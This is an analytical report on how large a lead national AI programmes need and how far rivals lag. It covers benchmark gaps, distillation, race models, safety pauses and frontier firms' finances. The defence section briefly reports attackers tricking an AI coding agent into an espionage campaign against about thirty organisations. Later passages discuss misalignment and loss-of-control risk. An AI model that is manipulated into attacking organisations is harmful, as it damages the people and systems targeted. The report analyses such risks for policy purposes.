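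Kimi K3 gave an early indication of how large that distance was. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot AI announced the model. They used ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model and 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most severe outcome, which the best closed models achieved on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

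Kimi K3 did better on a 32-step attack on a simulated network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest American models. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance. They also note that Kimi K3's overall score is based on a single benchmark and has a wide margin of error.

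### Why public scores can understate the lead

Analysts date models by public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, whereas Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason, which would bring Epoch AI's seven-month average to nine. The two months are a personal estimate, since outsiders can rarely tell when a company finished training a model.

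Developers can also train towards well-known tests, knowingly or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and found that the public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly. AISI likewise thinks its set-up slightly underestimated open-weight models, because it did not tune the tests to bring out their best performance.

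Scores that companies report themselves deserve the least trust. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, against the 83.8 per cent it gave for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* points out that nobody had independently verified the result and that it was only one measure. On Epoch AI's broader cyber index, GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

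### The lag of a programme with less compute

A new programme has no past scores, but growth rates give a rough estimate of how far behind it would be. The formula and the resulting figures are this report's own.

Let the leader's training compute multiply by gC each year and the efficiency of its algorithms by gA. The follower always has a fraction f of the leader's compute, and its algorithms are always *a* years old. Its effective compute is then smaller than the leader's by two factors, f for the chips and gA^(−a) for the older algorithms. The leader's own effective compute L years ago was smaller than today's by (gC × gA)^(−L). The lag is the value of L that makes the two equal:

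(gC × gA)^(−L) = f × gA^(−a)

Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides gives:

L = [ln(1/f) + a ln(gA)] / ln(gC gA)

A programme with a tenth of the leader's compute (f = 0.1) and equally good algorithms lags by L = 2.30 / 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months, if compute grows fivefold a year (gC = 5) and algorithmic efficiency threefold (gA = 3). If its algorithms are six months behind the leader's, the numerator rises to 2.85 and the lag to about 13 months.

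The pace of algorithmic progress is the least certain input. One check on it is DeepSeek-V3's six- to tenfold saving in compute over GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. That implies a yearly gain of 2.8 to 3.7 times, and perhaps more, since DeepSeek-V3 was also the better model. Another comes from the Institute for Progress, whose estimate, as ChinaTalk relays it, is that a 16-fold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. If compute grows fivefold a year, that implies a gA of about 2.6. The table adds 2 and 5 as round outer values:

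| gA | Lag with equal algorithms | Lag with algorithms six months old |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0 months | 13.8 months |
| 2.6 | 10.8 months | 13.0 months |
| 3 | 10.2 months | 12.6 months |
| 3.7 | 9.5 months | 12.2 months |
| 5 | 8.6 months | 11.6 months |

The follower's estimated lag barely changes with the rate of algorithmic progress, because two effects offset each other. When algorithms improve faster, a follower needs fewer months to make up for a given shortage of chips, but old algorithms set it back further. Its share of compute, f, matters more than either effect. At gC = 5 and gA = 3, each halving of f adds about three months to the lag, while each month its algorithms are out of date adds only 12 days.

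Of the programmes described earlier, Leicht's would have the smallest lag under this formula. It would have roughly as many chips as one American laboratory, so with algorithms six months old it would be between two and three months behind. Europe's five planned gigafactories would hold about a sixth as many chips. A single programme with all of those chips would still be about ten months behind, and would stay that close only if it kept expanding as fast as the leader.

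Slower growth in the leader's compute would lengthen the lag. If that compute only doubled each year, a programme with a tenth of it would be 15 months behind, because the leader would have needed longer to build up a tenfold advantage. The gap in capability would be the same, and a latecomer's money would still go further.

The formula assumes that progress is smooth and that both sides put the same share of their chips into training. It also assumes that an algorithm is equally useful at every scale, although some of the most important ones save more compute in larger training runs. It ignores differences in data and staff and, most importantly, copying. Given one-sixteenth of the leader's compute and equal algorithms, the formula puts China about 12 months behind, but the measured lag is closer to seven.

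### How followers catch up

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and meets less wind. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without the benefits of following, which roughly halve their lag. These benefits come through several channels, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Published research is the oldest way a lead is lost. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Followers benefit partly from learning that something can be done. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes a repeated cycle in which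 one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out how, then close the gap.

This can help only so much. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. The leaders also read followers' papers, such as DeepSeek's, and if everyone adopts the same idea, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold.

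Open weights give other programmes a finished model as well as the idea behind it. Any programme can download the best open model and train it further, which currently limits its overall lag behind the frontier to about four months plus the time its own work takes. This limit depends on companies continuing to release their weights, and they may stop. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has leaned towards closed releases and that Meta, once the most vocal advocate of openness, has moved away from it.

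The most discussed way to close a capability lead is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American firms now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. A follower can save compute by collecting the successful answers and training on them, which avoids much of the trial and error. Hindustan Times reports that when DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

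Copying has grown quickly, at least by the leading developers' own account. LawAI reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it was accusing five companies of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* describes a White House memo that made similar claims about foreign developers without naming any models. China denies the accusation.

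The followers' gain from distillation is harder to measure. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of the lead. At 15-fold yearly growth, that equals a fourfold increase in compute, which fits Epoch AI's guess that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but less than tenfold. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because both rely on the same experiments with DeepSeek's R1. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical, and finds that the campaigns Anthropic described in February had very mixed effects. According to ChinaTalk, 6.5 months is slightly too low for the total gain from all forms of following, partly because specialised training data that the leaders bought at a premium is often sold to others months later for much less.

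Anthropic and OpenAI have now hidden their models' step-by-step reasoning and tightened their detection of copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the harvested data by 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation matters as much as the institute thinks, the Chinese lag should grow towards a year over the next few releases. It may not, because companies can still get around these barriers. Resellers offer access to Claude through proxies abroad, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. In programming, where Chinese models are closest to American ones, a model's actions stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden, and a follower can check copied code by running it.

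Distillation alone cannot put a follower ahead. A student model learns most of what its teacher can do, but smaller students learn less. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, while models distilled from it scored 72.6 per cent with 32 billion parameters and 28.9 per cent with 1.5 billion. A follower still needs to do its own reinforcement learning to make a model reliable at long tasks.

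Staff moves spread know-how that companies don't publish, as when researchers went from OpenAI to Mistral. But the richer companies usually outbid the others. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Noahpinion warns that the Trump administration is pushing Chinese talent out of the United States, which could turn staff moves from an advantage for the leaders into a disadvantage.

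Theft could close a capability gap faster than anything else, but there is less evidence about it than about other ways of catching up. The think tank CNAS (2026) lists industrial espionage as one of three ways for China to catch up, along with chips and distillation. ChinaTalk counts stolen weights among the benefits of following, but doesn't estimate how many months they would save. Someone who stole the leader's finished model and had enough chips to run it would match the leader immediately. The gap would reopen as the leader trained successors, unless the thief stole again or learned enough from the copy to improve on it. Stolen methods would help for longer because they would also improve the thief's own training runs.

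### How leaders pull away

Export controls on chips reduce a rival's share of compute. Halving that share would add about three months to the rival's lag, though smuggling and foreign cloud services undo some of the effect. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap between the United States and China was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because the American building boom was outpacing what China could buy or make. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, has said the gap may be widening.

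When a leader keeps its methods secret, followers have to work with older algorithms. By the formula, even a full year's delay in learning those methods adds only about five months to the lead, less than cutting a rival's compute by three quarters would. Keeping model outputs from rivals probably matters more, if the estimates of how much distillation helps them are right.

Keeping whole models for internal use combines both kinds of secrecy. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, China would look six months closer on public scores, which would mislead any government that relied on them. Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so ChinaTalk argues that the true gap would hold steady or even widen.

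The final way to widen a lead is to have AI do the research. A company with the best models and the most chips can run more automated researchers than its rivals, and so find better algorithms sooner. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the gains noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected them to become decisive within a few years. There is still no good measurement of how much automation has widened any lead. It may not widen leads much, because Chinese models are strong at programming, which lets followers automate their research too, though with fewer chips.

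Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the loopholes in chip controls and stopped distillation. The company would gain from both measures. A 12-month lead is plausible, since a 16-fold advantage in compute gives roughly that if the rival does not copy the leader. At the growth rates used above, a 24-month lead would require 225 times the rival's effective compute, which would take a much larger gap in chips or a large speed-up in the leader's research.

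Suppose that automation doubled the pace of the leader's algorithmic progress, so that gA rose from 3 to 9, while a follower with a tenth of the compute stayed at 3. After a year, the leader's advantage in effective compute would have tripled, from 10 times to 30. The lag would have grown only from 10.2 months to 10.7, because the leader was now making far more progress each month. It would pass 14 months a year later. Anyone who tracked the lead only in months would notice the change about a year late.

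## How large a lead each purpose requires

Governments want sovereign AI for at least five purposes. In rising order of difficulty, they are keeping essential services running after access is cut off, defending against attackers who have good models, bargaining for access, pausing for safety work without being overtaken, and preventing anyone else from building advanced AI. Few writers estimate how many months of lead any of these requires, so most of the thresholds below are inferences from the measured gaps.

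### Essential services after a cut-off

A lag of two years or more is tolerable for fixed tasks, such as summarising an office's case files, because a model that is good enough for them stays good enough when a newer foreign model appears. The sovereign model that Malagon and colleagues costed, of roughly 2024 standard, would still be adequate for such work.

For a country that buys its AI abroad, unreliable supply is often a bigger problem than an older model. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht describes three risks. Suppliers can raise prices or withhold the full version, which a buyer can counter with software that works with several companies' models. They can ration computing power, as oil exporters ration oil, and a buyer can't stockpile inference, so it needs several suppliers or chips at home. They can also cut the country off entirely, for which he recommends secure domestic data centres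 for national-security work and a developer, such as Mistral, that European allies would keep in business as a shared fallback. He thinks a country that ran its whole economy on its own models in peacetime would run out of money before the crisis came.

A two-year lag is too long where the other side also has AI. Leicht expects companies and individuals to produce more regulatory filings, legal challenges and fake media than a poorly equipped administration can process. A tax office is partly in a contest with taxpayers who use current models, so it can probably tolerate a lag of only months.

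### Defence against attackers with good models

A defender has to keep up with its attackers, who may not be at the frontier. Some criminals rely on open-weight models, which in 2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. A defender can run the same models, so it can be as well equipped as these criminals without frontier access.

State attackers may not lag behind the frontier. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed the first known espionage campaign carried out largely by AI. The attackers, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, had tricked its coding agent into working against about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A country without access to Anthropic's models would have had to defend against that attack with weaker AI, so the tolerable lag against such opponents is close to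 zero.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company as the best one 18 months earlier, at about £65 an attempt. If the number of steps grew at a constant percentage rate, a model six months behind the best would have completed a little over half as many.

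A lead in AI matters less for defending a well-run network. The AI-run attacks seen so far exploited unpatched software, default passwords and exposed services, and they were noisy enough to detect fairly easily. Frontier models also find flaws faster than organisations can repair them, so a defender with the best model but too few engineers gains little from it.

A lead gives cyber defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that an open-weight developer that stayed four months behind would put the United States "on a clock", because any dangerous ability would reach everyone after four months. Other countries get that head start only if a developer admits their companies to a restricted scheme, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Leicht expects admission to depend on security standards and on a company's ties to China. For cyber defence, a place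 in such a scheme is more useful than a national model six months behind the leading models.

### Bargaining for access

A country can bargain without a model of its own if it has something else the supplier wants. Leicht prefers that the country offer data centres, hosting computing capacity for an American developer in return for access to the developer's models on the same terms as American customers. He thinks a gigawatt within one to two years would be attractive.

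A national model strengthens a country's negotiating position because the country loses less if talks fail. But anyone can already download an open-weight model about four months behind the frontier. As long as that is true, a national model that is further behind adds almost nothing. If the best open models were no longer available, even a national model a year behind the frontier would help a little.

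Other sources of leverage don't involve models. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests that middle powers pool their control over parts of the chip supply chain. The United States could break up such a coalition by tempting members away one at a time. But it could do the same to Leicht's $500 billion project, and a failed negotiation would cost far less than a failed project. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends being ready to side with China if Washington refuses access. Countries that depend on American troops would struggle to make that threat believable.

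A lagging country can also offer restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models rivalry between states and describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

Leicht points out that the June 2026 shutdown would not have broken an equal-access agreement, because Americans lost Fable 5 too. Unrelated disputes can also disrupt agreements with Washington. Talks on a technology deal with Britain ran into trouble after the American side raised food standards. Leicht therefore prefers contracts with the developers, who would then have a reason to lobby their own government for exemptions.

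### Leicht's dilemma

A fast follower is a developer that aims to stay a fixed number of months behind the frontier. Leicht thinks that governments should not fund a large public project to create one. His argument has five steps:

1. Either the American government restricts frontier models tightly, or they remain on sale.
2. If it restricts them, the reason will be that they give their owners a decisive economic or military advantage, and a country in second place will still be at the leader's mercy.
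3. Restriction also makes following harder. Outsiders can't train on the outputs of models they can't use, and the leaders' private coding agents speed up the leaders' research.
4. If the models remain on sale, importing them is cheaper than building worse ones.
5. A follower is therefore a poor use of public money in both cases.

He told 80,000 Hours that a follower which does all its own research would spend almost as much as a frontier developer and still be four months behind. He does not object to private followers that need little support. They can supply secure models for uses that don't need frontier capabilities, and these models can be trained further on confidential data.

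The second step holds for contests but not for fixed tasks. A hospital that loses its foreign model can recover much of the benefit with a year-old one, whatever the American army is using. Leicht's own advice to keep Mistral as a fallback depends on this. His position is consistent, since a shared reserve costs much less than trying to reach the frontier, but a trailing model does keep critical functions running at a basic level even in a lockdown.

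The first step ignores the possibility that the situation could change. In June 2026 the models became unavailable overnight, and a government has to prepare before it knows whether it will be cut off. Insurance is worth buying if it costs less than the probability of a cut-off multiplied by the loss the insurance would prevent.

A national developer that trails the frontier has to compete with stored open-weight models, which cost almost nothing. Suppose a cut-off of foreign AI services put $100 million of public services at risk, and a stored model would save $80 million of that while a newer national model would save $90 million. The national model would save only $10 million more than the stored one. Protecting services against a cut-off is a good reason to keep a trailing model, but it only weakly justifies paying a company to train new ones, unless open releases stop for years.

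The evidence on the third step is less bleak than Leicht suggests. ChinaTalk's estimate of what Chinese developers gain from following implies that their lag would roughly double if they could no longer see what frontier developers were doing. A lag of that size could still be very damaging. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that even a permanent two-month lag could compound, as those with the better models use them for research, production and corporate espionage.

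Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* disputes the fourth step. It proposes that middle powers jointly fund an open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive. A country that imports all its AI would gain from lower prices. Leicht replies that American companies would resent having only four months to profit from each model. He also fears that governments would force their own firms to use the inferior product. Chinese open-weight models already provide much of the competition, so the strongest reason to build a joint model is as a precaution against losing them.

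AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a leader can lock its models away if their value is mainly military, but has to spread them through the economy if their value is mainly economic. This also supports Leicht, because it makes a lockdown most likely when second place is worth least. Overall, his argument is a reason not to spend hundreds of billions on a follower, but it doesn't rule out a cheap reserve.

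### A model of the race

A developer that pauses for safety stops making its AI more capable until it is confident that people can control it. If its rivals carry on, it may lose its place. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reduced this problem to a simple game:

1. Each of n teams receives a capability c at random, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
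3. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI.
4. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A small μ means that teams differ little in skill, so cutting safety is an effective way to win. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

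When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6. A leader facing a more hostile rival therefore needs a larger lead to choose the same level of safety.

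When the teams don't know even their own capabilities, they all choose s = μ/(en). A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). Both have the same maximum of 1. At μ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
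| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always increases the risk. Adding teams usually does too, but it can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams cut back on safety and a weak team rarely beats four others.

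Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. This result depends partly on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, which weakens it as an argument against publishing test results.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, removed that assumption by adding luck. In their two-state version, the chance that state i wins is

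P(i wins) = exp(m kᵢ) / [exp(m kᵢ) + exp(m kⱼ)]

where k is capability minus safety and m is how decisive a small advantage is. At m = 2, a state half a point ahead wins 73 per cent of the time. As m grows, the result approaches the 2013 rule. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except when m is high, since states that discover a wide gap compete less. Whether openness helps therefore depends on how far a small lead settles the outcome.

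The 2013 model also has each team choose its safety level only once, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out. Real developers watch one another and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop permanently at any time. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, they may race until a disaster happens, because neither expects the other to respond to a halt in time. Faster detection can even hurt at first, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop.

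The value of a lead also depends on how hostile the rival is. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, provided that the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is weak. A capable and very hostile laggard may use it sooner. A lead of a few months over such a rival doesn't guarantee that the leader gets to decide how carefully the technology is used.

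### How long a pause a lead can pay for

None of these models measures a lead in months. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, did so in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Each of his plans suits a different amount of political will, and so of time:

- Plan A assumes a strong international agreement that removes most of the pressure to race. It allows about ten years for safety work.
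- Plan B assumes that the American government makes its companies' lead a top security priority, which allows one to three years.
- Plan C relies on a leading company that is willing to spend its own lead on safety. It has at most nine months, and probably much less.
- Plan D assumes that the company will spend almost none of its lead. A few dozen concerned employees at most do what they can with cheap precautions.

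Consider a programme under Plan C with a rival four months behind. It halts development for six months of safety work. Its leaders then take two months to agree on whether to resume, and development stays stopped while they talk. The rival never stops:

shortfall = halt + decision time − lead = 6 + 2 − 4 = 4 months

The programme is four months behind when it resumes, and it would have needed an eight-month lead to be level at that point. A firm whose chief executive could decide in a week would have needed a lead of a little over six months, and a coalition that took four months to decide would have needed ten.

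A coalition also takes time to agree on a halt. It can keep training its models during the debate, which preserves its lead but brings the danger closer, or stop training first and use up more of the lead. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a draft plan by the research group Forethought, would let a simple majority settle most questions, but deployment would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Those safeguards could add most to the delay when the programme tries to resume. The plan would compensate by giving the project a monopoly, so that it could pause for months without a competitor.

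The shortfall disappears if the rival stops too. If it notices the halt after one month and stops as well, and both resume on the same day, a lead of one month is enough. However, the rival needs proof of the halt, and inspections can expose military secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) suggests that states could limit the exposure by separating the data centres that train the most advanced AI from those that run military systems.

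No rule yet obliges rivals to stop. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) notes that the White House accord that six leading companies signed in September 2026 requires controls and audits but sets no speed limit. Gan models a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating the programming of AI to surpassing human scientists in every field. Three competing companies get through it in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. The inputs come from a hypothetical scenario and are not forecasts, so the comparison between policies is more useful than the percentages. In the model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three.

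In Gan's equations, an early halt also sets a company back less than a late one, because each company's stock of chips keeps growing while it waits. If a leader and a rival have equal chips and the rival begins its takeoff four months later, an eight-month halt at the very start makes the leader finish less than two months after the rival. The same halt from month 15, halfway up Gan's capability scale, makes it finish more than five months after. However, it's uncertain whether safety researchers would learn as much about dangerous models from the weaker ones available during an early halt.

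### Preventing anyone else from building

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a technological or other superiority large enough for complete world domination. A project with such an advantage could stop everyone else from building a rival AI. Bostrom thought the lead needed to gain this advantage would depend on how fast the takeoff was. If the takeoff lasted days or weeks, a project a few weeks ahead could finish before anyone else had really begun. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably advance together.

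An 18-month takeoff lies in between. In Gan's model, if a rival has the same chips but starts four months later, it is about 64 per cent of the way up the capability scale when the leader finishes. If it starts twelve months later, it is at about 23 per cent. A twelve-month lead would be much stronger than a four-month lead, though not necessarily decisive.

The leader would still have to turn a better AI into power over other states, which could mean building factories and weapons. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but that four-year lead did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, might help the leader gain power faster, but nobody knows how much faster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the winner's advantage as a variable that ranges from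 none to total and depends partly on how quickly winning in AI leads to a military advantage.

A large lead may also provoke an attack before the leader can benefit from it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any rival that came close to dominance through AI. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction. An attacker could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. If this argument is right, a visible one-year lead would be less secure than a small one, because it would give rivals a motive and time to act.

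Research on earlier arms races offers some support. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2016 model by Bas and Coe in which preventive war depends more on how soon a state is expected to finish a weapon than on whether it is building one. The danger of sabotage would then be greatest just before the leader succeeded.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the threat is unlikely to succeed, partly because it lacks the clarity of nuclear deterrence. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but a government may not know how close a foreign laboratory is to superintelligence, or which advance justifies a strike. Copies of a model can also survive the loss of a data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated some of these problems and proposed that states spell out their responses in advance and use inspections to prevent mistakes.

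But even temporary sabotage can matter. A leader four months ahead that lost three months' work to an attack would have a one-month lead, too short for the pause in the earlier example. The United States could set back a middle-power coalition without an attack by refusing to sell it chips.

A leader could instead give rivals less reason to attack. Under Forethought's plan, countries that agreed not to train frontier models would be offered shares and cheap access, and founding members would all hold switches that could shut down the data centres. The Effective Altruism Forum essay proposes that the leader train its superintelligence to refuse orders to crush other states, but acknowledges that this would be very hard to verify, since the leader might later retrain or replace the AI. Fear of losing could also undermine these arrangements. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*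 (2026) warns that officials may accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

The last column of the table uses the gaps measured in 2026, when the United States and China were three to nine months apart and no American company clearly led the others.

| Purpose | Required lead or tolerable lag | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Keep essential services running | A lag of two years or more for fixed tasks; months where the other side uses AI | Any state with stored open-weight models and enough chips to run them |
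| Defend against attackers | A lag of four to seven months against criminals with open-weight models; almost none against leading states | Against criminals, any state that runs the best open-weight models; against leading states, the United States and those to whom its developers give full access |
| Bargain for access | No model if the country has other leverage; otherwise a lag of under about four months | China through its models; the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea through chips; the Gulf states, to a lesser degree, through money and energy |
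| Pause for six months while rivals continue | A lead of just over six months for a quick firm, eight or more for a slow coalition | Possibly the United States against China, if all its developers stop together; no single firm and no coalition |
| Prevent anyone else from building | Weeks in a very fast takeoff; probably well over a year in a slower one, plus protection from sabotage | Nobody |

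## Private firms

A frontier firm raises money, buys or rents computing power to train a model, and sells access to the model. Sales and money from new investors then pay for more computing power and a better model. The firm has to order chips a year or more before it knows what the better model will earn, so it depends on investors to cover the cost until the revenue comes in.

The results for the third quarter of 2026 show how differently this works out in practice:

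| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX's AI division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion | $7.56 billion |
| Change on the previous quarter | Up 47% | Up about 50% | Nearly tripled |
| Operating result | Loss of $0.57 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion, before $2.6 billion of pay in shares | Profit of $0.43 billion |
| Main funding in 2026 | $107.3 billion from a share sale and a private placement in November | $122 billion in March, $11–15 billion in November | Part of the $85.7 billion SpaceX raised in June |

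Nobody has audited these figures. Anthropic's come from its share prospectus, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that they are unaudited. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, published its figures in a quarterly report, which auditors review but do not audit. OpenAI's are the least certain. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* took them from documents the company had shown to investors.

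### Revenue, commitments and investors

Anthropic comes closest to funding itself. Its loss came mainly from $5 billion of computing capacity bought on costly short-term contracts and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The much larger net loss in the headlines, $104 billion over nine months, is mostly an accounting charge that arose because Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the notes rose in value with the company.

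In November Anthropic disclosed spending commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and more than outsiders had estimated. About half falls due before December 2030, or some $107 billion a year. In the third quarter, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 58 cents for every dollar of revenue. To keep that ratio while paying $107 billion a year, it would need about 2.7 times its current revenue. Reaching that level would take eight months at the third quarter's growth rate, but more than two and a half years at 10 per cent a quarter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth had already slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter.

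Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its stock-market debut on 19 November raised another $79.4 billion, and six technology companies bought $26 billion of shares privately. Together, these sums are more than three times the $69.8 billion of commitments due within twelve months.

OpenAI depends far more on investors. It spends roughly $2.10 for each dollar it earns, so investors have to cover about half its costs. In the autumn it set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A fall in AI shares and doubts about spending on data centres forced it to lower both figures, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing the broadcaster CNBC, later put the round at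 $15 billion, or about four months of operating losses. OpenAI still has money raised in March and about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, but investors changed their minds within weeks, which is a risk for any government planning to rely on the company.

### Meta and xAI

Money and chips have not been enough to put Meta and xAI among the leaders. Meta has plenty of chips and can fund research from advertising. When its models disappointed in 2025, it could afford a second attempt, which few companies could. It recruited heavily and put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge. Axios reported that Meta released Muse Spark, its first model under him, in April 2026. In late September, however, Anthropic's models held the top two places on the Artificial Analysis index.

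xAI did reach the front, briefly, in July 2025. That was two years after its launch, so a newcomer with enough money and chips can catch up. But xAI could not stay there. In August 2026 Musk renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026), which relays reporting by the *New York Times*. In November the head of the AI division told staff that they were falling behind Anthropic.

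xAI used less than half the capacity of its Colossus data centre during 2025, so it was short of something other than chips, such as good research ideas, people to carry them out or customers. By contrast, Anthropic had more demand than it could serve by the autumn of 2026, though it had only $4.59 billion of revenue in 2025 and rented most of its computing power.

SpaceX still earns money from Musk's chips by renting them to Anthropic and Google. It doesn't disclose the rental income separately, but Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* calculates that Anthropic alone would have paid $3.75 billion in the third quarter at the price in SpaceX's prospectus. Even so, the division spent $16.4 billion on new equipment that quarter, more than twice its revenue. A state whose national model failed could also rent out its chips to recover some of its spending,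 but only while leading firms are short of chips.

### In what sense a firm is independent

No private firm runs a fully sovereign programme, because the host government has the most power over a firm, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed.

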